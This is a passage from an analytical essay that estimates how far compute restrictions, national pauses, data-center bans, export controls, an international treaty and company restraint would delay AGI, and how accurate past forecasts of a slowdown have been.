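People who want a long delay disagree about whether restricting compute would be enough. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Another expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the sharing of discoveries too. Kokotajlo replied that limits on what researchers may say to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the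 risks.

### A national pause

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. AGI would meet that definition, so the permanent ban would cover it too.

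The pause alone could last for years. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and its main mortgage rules took effect in 2014. But a pause delays AGI by less than its length if companies keep buying chips. In the reference case, stopping software progress for two years would delay AGI by 0.9 years if the compute available for training kept growing 4x a year, because companies could train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. If chip purchases stopped as well, the delay would be the full two years.

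### A ban on new data centers

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Companies can avoid local ballot measures by building elsewhere in the country, but they would have to build abroad to avoid a national moratorium.

Members of the AI Futures Project have estimated what would happen if compute stopped growing. Companies would keep the chips they have, so a moratorium would change nothing at first, and the loss would come from the missing growth. The group assumes that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. On that assumption, experiment compute that grows two- to threefold a year raises research effort by 30% to 55% a year. Staff growth adds 10% to 20%.

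Without new compute, research effort would grow only about 30% as fast as before. Software progress would gradually slow toward 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the first 12 years. Software provides roughly half of all AI progress, and the rest comes from growth in training compute, which would stop. AI would therefore improve at about a quarter of its normal speed over those 12 years.

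This fits the group's model, in which stopping growth at the start of 2027 delays the automated coder by nine years. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delays it far less, but getting from the automated coder to superintelligence then takes four years instead of 16 months.

A real moratorium would be weaker than this, because companies could put newer chips in their existing buildings. If chip performance per watt keeps improving by 40% a year, compute would still grow 1.4x a year under a worldwide ban that took full effect in 2028. In the reference case, the ban would delay AGI by 2.6 years if software progress kept its pace, by about four years if it slowed partially and gradually, and by 11 years if it slowed in full proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If only the United States imposed the ban, much of the construction would move abroad and the delay might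 be one year.

### China and export controls

An American pause can last only as long as the American lead, unless the US government is willing to fall behind. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind in raw capability. They think China would take longer than that to catch up if American companies stopped, about a year, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. They conclude that national limits can gain at most a year or so, unless China decides to slow down too.

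Export controls on chips delay Chinese developers but not the leading American ones. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centers.

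The disadvantage would grow over time. If computing power per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, then after five years a company stuck with today's chips would pay about seven times as much as its rivals for the same computing. Export controls could therefore let the United States pause for longer, but they don't delay AGI if American companies keep developing it.

### An international halt

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, relies on a treaty with China. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that they then let AI improve under a shared limit. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and the governments hold it there until about 2040.

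This plan delays superintelligence until 2040, but AGI arrives in the mid-2030s, perhaps five years later than without the treaty. Even the best-known plan for slowing AI would therefore not delay AGI into the late 2030s, although its authors want a long delay and assume that the American government makes every decision well.

Each side would have to verify that the other was not cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology to monitor data centers needs another one to two years of work. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, includes equipment that would let chips run existing models but not train new ones, and audits that reveal what a data center is doing without exposing company secrets.

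Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. That timeline also depends on slowing research, because software progress of 3x a year would cut the compute required to 1.5% of its original level in under four years. Plan A therefore requires companies to publish new algorithms and lets a joint body decide which are too dangerous to use.

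Enforcement is harder than inspection. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that a government that broke the treaty could use all this compute at once. By the plan's own estimate, every tenfold increase in compute makes the final acceleration to superintelligence about five times as fast, so it would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and around 600 times as fast in 2040.

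To deter cheating, each country would keep its data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that either would carry out the threat, since the other would destroy its data centers in return. It tentatively favors limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly.

Treaties also end. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear agreements lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt to all AI development starting in 2029 would have to last about six years to push the reference case to mid-2037. If the world's compute grew 1.6x a year during the halt, companies would finish the remaining work faster afterward, and the delay would be 4.9 years.

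### Restraint by companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also wants AI companies to slow down enough to build AI safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. It instead proposes laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

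A company that pauses alone can delay AGI only by the length of its lead. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, so if either company stopped, the other could continue with little delay. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would support slowing down if others did too.

An agreement among AI companies to slow down could be illegal. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. AP reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed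 guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the problem because the companies would not have to agree with each other.

### Competition and public pressure

Competition has weakened such measures before. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Rivals are unlikely to accept strict rules voluntarily if a company that publicly asks for a slowdown also lobbies for weak ones.

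But politics changed quickly in 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and says the shift is most noticeable among Trump administration officials. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on pacing AI. Sanders then became the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

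Congress has changed direction on state laws as well. The Great American AI Act, a draft from earlier in the year, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three bills now under discussion would override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and a poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27 but says it would have been far outside mainstream politics a year ago.

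Public pressure has made moderate limits much more likely, and a law passed in 2027 would leave time to affect AGI's arrival if it were otherwise due in 2031. Public pressure has raised the chance of a long halt by less, which also needs China's agreement and has to survive changes of government in both countries.

### Delays by type of measure

The table gives delays to AGI in the reference case. They are simple arithmetic and rough judgments, not published forecasts. A company's internal AGI counts as an arrival, even if the public can't use it.

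| Measure | What it delays | Delay in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports and audits | Very little | under 0.1 |
| Approval before public release | Release, by one to six months | about 0 |
| Chip export controls | Chinese developers | about 0 |
| Nine-month wait before new models do AI research | Development | 0.3 |
| Fivefold cut in research compute in the US | Development | 0.6–1.2 |
| Two-year US pause | Release and development | 0.9–2.0, less if China overtakes |
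| US ban on new data centers from 2028 | Development | about 1 |
| Worldwide ban on new data centers from 2028 | Development | 2.6–11 |
| Six-year international halt from 2029 | Release and development | 4.9–6.0 |
| Permanent international halt | Release and development | as long as it holds |

The measures most likely to pass by 2028 would probably delay an AGI-level system by about half a year, to the start of 2032. There is perhaps a one in ten chance of an international agreement strict enough to push it into the late 2030s.

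## How the delays combine

The best guesses so far are delays of two years each from chips and the limits of current methods, 1.3 years from a missing idea, one year each from electricity and an investment crash, and half a year each from data and regulation. These delays add up to 8.3 years, which, added to the reference case, puts an AGI-level system in late 2039. But that total counts some of the lost time two or three times and leaves out AI's help with research.

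### Limits on the same quantity

Chips, electricity and money all limit compute. If a company has enough chips for a 10 GW data center but only 6 GW of power, it can run only 60% of the chips, and buying more would not help until it found more power.

If the milder power shortage and the gradual chip slowdown happen together, AGI arrives in late 2032, a delay of 1.3 years. The chip slowdown alone would cause the same delay, and the power shortage alone would cause a delay of 1.2 years. Power is the tighter limit at first. At the end of 2030, companies have enough chips for 60 times the training compute of 2026 but enough power for only 32 times. Chip supply grows more slowly after that, and from mid-2032 chips are the tighter limit.

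This assumes that companies keep their surplus chips and switch them on when power arrives. If they cancel the orders, compute grows each year at the lower of the two rates and the combined delay is 1.8 years, less than the 2.5 years obtained by adding the separate delays. If software also slows in full proportion to compute, the combined delay is 5.9 years. AGI would then arrive in mid-2037, although neither obstacle alone would delay it past 2035.

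### Delays that add up

Delays add when one task can't start until another has finished. For example, after everything else is ready, an AI system might still need four rounds of practice at management decisions, each taking six months to show results. If the chip slowdown makes everything else 1.3 years late, those two years of practice also start 1.3 years late, and the total delay is 3.3 years.

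Two obstacles can even delay AGI by more than the sum of their separate delays if they slow different inputs. In the reference case, halving compute growth at the end of 2028 delays AGI by 1.0 years if software keeps its pace, and halving software progress delays it by 0.7 years. Halving both delays it by 2.6 years, because neither input can make up for the slowdown in the other. A chip shortage combined with a strict limit on AI research might have this effect.

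If the automated coder arrives later, the step from there to superintelligence can also take longer. In a discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, settings that put the automated coder in January 2040 gave about 4.2 more years until superintelligence, compared with 2.7 years under settings with faster growth in time horizons. One of the model's developers thought the main reason for the difference was that compute would be growing more slowly by 2040.

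The search for a missing idea can continue during a chip shortage. If the shortage delays everything else until mid-2033 and researchers find the idea in mid-2034, AGI is three years late, not the five years we would get by adding the two delays. This assumes researchers can search as well with fewer chips, which is doubtful if finding the idea requires large experiments.

### When one problem causes another

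Investors may pay for fewer chips if AI models disappoint them. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, includes this kind of link by having investors change their plans when AI surprises them. Whitfill and colleagues point out that growth in staff and compute also tends to slow together, because the same investment pays for both.

Links like these make both a very long delay and no delay at all more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that disappointing models and an investment crash each have a 20% chance of happening. If they are independent, there is a 4% chance of both and a 64% chance of neither. If disappointing models raise the chance of a crash to 60%, while its overall chance stays at 20%, the chance of both rises to 12% and the chance of neither rises to 72%. The average number of problems is the same in both cases.

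Some links work in the opposite direction. Rapid progress attracts money, which makes a funding shortage less likely, but it also alarms voters and politicians, as it did in 2026.

### Size and likelihood

An obstacle's effect on the average delay depends on both its likelihood and its severity. A one in ten chance of a six-year international halt adds 0.6 years to the average, about as much as the half year expected from ordinary regulation, but only the halt could push AGI into the late 2030s.

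The table uses the best guesses from the reference case. Few sources give a probability for any of these obstacles, and the entries marked as guesses are rough judgments.

| Obstacle | How it acts | Delay in years if it happens | Likelihood | How long it lasts | Early sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower growth in chip supply | Limits compute | 2 | Likely, according to Edelman and Ho | Until new plants and machines catch up | World compute grows less than 2x a year |
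| Loss of Taiwan's chip plants | Stops most new chips | 3 | No estimate | 4–5 years | Shipments stop |
| Severe power shortage | Leaves chips unused | 3 | Unlikely (guess) | 3–5 years | Delivered chips wait for power |
| Investment crash | Reduces chip orders | 1 | No estimate | About 3 years | Companies cancel leases and orders |
| Data shortage | Makes extra compute less useful | 2 | Under 50% (guess) | Until substitutes work | Larger models barely improve outside code and mathematics |
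| Missing idea | Blocks an ability that AGI needs | 2.7 on average | 50% that AGI needs one (guess) | Until someone finds it | Judgment stays poor as test scores rise |
| Limits of current methods | Slow open-ended work | 2 | Over 50% for a slowdown by the end of 2027, according to Kokotajlo in December 2025 | Unclear | Time horizons double every seven months again |
| Ordinary regulation | Slows some research | 0.5 | Likely (guess) | As long as the law | A limit on research compute passes |
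| International halt | Stops development | 5–6 | 10% (guess) | As long as the treaty | The US and China agree on inspections |

Kokotajlo's probability was for a slowdown in measured trends, not for the full two-year delay.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changes to a forecasting model can move its dates as much as a real obstacle would. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, Lifland's settings put the superhuman coder, a slightly stricter milestone than the automated coder, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The group divided this delay of about five years into four parts:

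| Change to the model | Approximate delay in years |
| --- | --- |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 |
| Experiment compute counted as an input to research | 1 |
| Revised values for other settings | 1 |

Of the causes of the two-year change, only the slower growth in compute and staff resembles the obstacles in this comparison. Much of the change came from correcting mistakes in the old model, which had a bug in its estimate of how much AI was helping and ignored the growing difficulty of finding software improvements.

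The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend matters just as much. Kokotajlo's settings make each doubling easier than the last. Replacing that assumption with steady exponential growth delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, steady growth gave 2030. The developer in the discussion had to raise the doubling time to 9.5 months to get a date in the late 2030s (December 2039). *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months.

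New evidence can move the dates by years too. Before METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 as it would be without AI's help, and the median moved to February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, because this ruled out many of the fastest simulations.

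Models built on different principles give dates for AGI that differ by more years than most of these obstacles would add. *GATE* gives 2034 with its median settings, while Davidson's updated model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. In *GATE*, the speed of automation depends mainly on how much more compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate the first ones, and nobody can measure that difference yet.

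In a simpler model that Epoch AI published in 2023, the median date for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's was 2029, but the 90th percentile was 2084. The model gave a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and only 91% by 2100. The chance rises slowly after 2050 because the model limits both spending and improvements in algorithms. If AI has not reached that level of impact by the time growth slows, it may not do so for decades. Epoch AI warned that such models can exaggerate the chance of very late dates.

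### How forecasts of a stall have done

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Most were too slow:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting world events) | $100 billion by July |
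| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and AI company leaders forecast more accurately than Todd, though developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

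Other forecasts were accurate or predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI found that the median predictions in a survey about 2025 were close on most tests. Respondents expected a best result of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Their largest error was on a hacking test, where their prediction was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and later raised this to 75%.

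Predictions of a slowdown have failed so far, including one sketched in *METR Time Horizons* that time horizons would return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

A year without a slowdown should lower the estimated chance that one is about to begin, but not to zero. If a slowdown has a 50% chance of starting within two years, and the risk stays constant until it starts, then after a first year without one there is still a 29% chance that it starts in the second.

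The forecasts in Todd's comparison are also less independent than they look. Many were wrong because the faster trend continued, so together they are closer to one large miss than to a dozen separate ones. They also covered a period in which companies could still get more chips, power and money every year. Their record is good evidence against expecting current methods to stall at any moment, but weak evidence about a shortage of EUV machines in 2029, because nobody predicted that such a shortage would slow AI by 2026.

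A physical limit may not affect AI's test scores until companies reach it. For example, they could keep training larger models at the usual pace until they had bought all the available wafers. Chipmakers' order books and delivery times would show a coming shortage earlier. Fast progress on tests has also not meant equally fast progress everywhere, and forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by 2026.

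### The reference case from December 2026

At its original pace, the reference case covers 1.08 of its six orders of magnitude during 2026, but actual progress was probably faster. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would cover about two orders of magnitude and leave four. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised by a rate from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, which would leave 4.6 to 2.8 orders of magnitude. METR's estimate for all developers together is 1.4 times, which would leave 4.5. These conversions assume that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of points to Anthropic's capability index.

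The table assumes that four orders of magnitude of progress remain before an AGI-level system. In the middle column, progress falls back to its 2025 rate in January 2027. In the last column, it stays at twice that rate, with all the extra speed coming from software, and an AGI-level system arrives in November 2028. That is seven months sooner than in the earlier case where software progress tripled at the end of 2026, mainly because less progress remains. Each range runs from the delay if software progress keeps its own pace to the delay if it slows in proportion to compute (or, in a data shortage, loses half its value). The delays are in years and come from simple arithmetic, not published forecasts.

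| Obstacle | Original reference case | Progress returns to its 2025 rate | Progress stays twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute growth halves at the end of 2028 | 1.0–2.6 | 0.7–1.7 | 0 |
| Chip supply slows gradually from 2028 | 1.3–4.2 | 0.8–2.5 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Taiwanese chip production stops at the start of 2027 | 2.5–4.5 | 2.5–4.5 | 0.7–4.5 |
| Power grows only 20% a year from 2028 | 1.9–6.0 | 1.5–4.5 | 0.2–1.4 |
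| Spending on chips stays at half the 2027 plan for three years | 0.4–0.8 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Training data runs short from 2028 | 1.4–3.6 | 1.0–2.7 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Worldwide ban on new data centers from 2028 | 2.6–11 | 2.0–8.4 | 0.2–2.7 |
| Six-year international halt from 2029 | 4.9–6.0 | 4.9–6.0 | 0 |
| Open-ended work stays 25-fold behind | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| One missing idea, if AGI needs one | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
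| Arrival of AGI without any obstacle | mid-2031 | September 2030 | November 2028 |

Delays from obstacles that start in 2028 or later again shrink the most, while the loss of Taiwan's chip plants still causes a long delay in the middle column. An international halt has its full effect if it comes in time and no effect otherwise.

The delay from a missing idea grows because researchers have less time to find the idea before everything else is ready. The figures are for a case where nobody found it during 2026 and AI doesn't help with the search. If AI made discovery three times as fast, the delay in the last column would be about one year.

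The best guesses can also be combined without counting the same time twice, which gives a total delay of 5.7 years in the original reference case. Chips, power and investment together cause about two years of this, and the limits of current methods cause another two. Data and regulation add half a year each. A missing idea adds about 0.7 years on average, less than before because the other delays give researchers more time to find it. If AI speeds up research, it halves the delays from compute and data and brings AGI forward by another year and a half, leaving a delay of about three years.

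The same rough judgments, applied to the shorter distance, give these dates:

| Starting point | AI doesn't speed up research | AI speeds up research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | Spring 2037 | Second half of 2034 |
| December 2026 | Autumn 2035 | About 2031 |

These dates include an average delay for a missing idea. A small chance of a very long wait raises that average, so the dates are later than a median forecast would be. They don't account for a war over Taiwan or an international halt.
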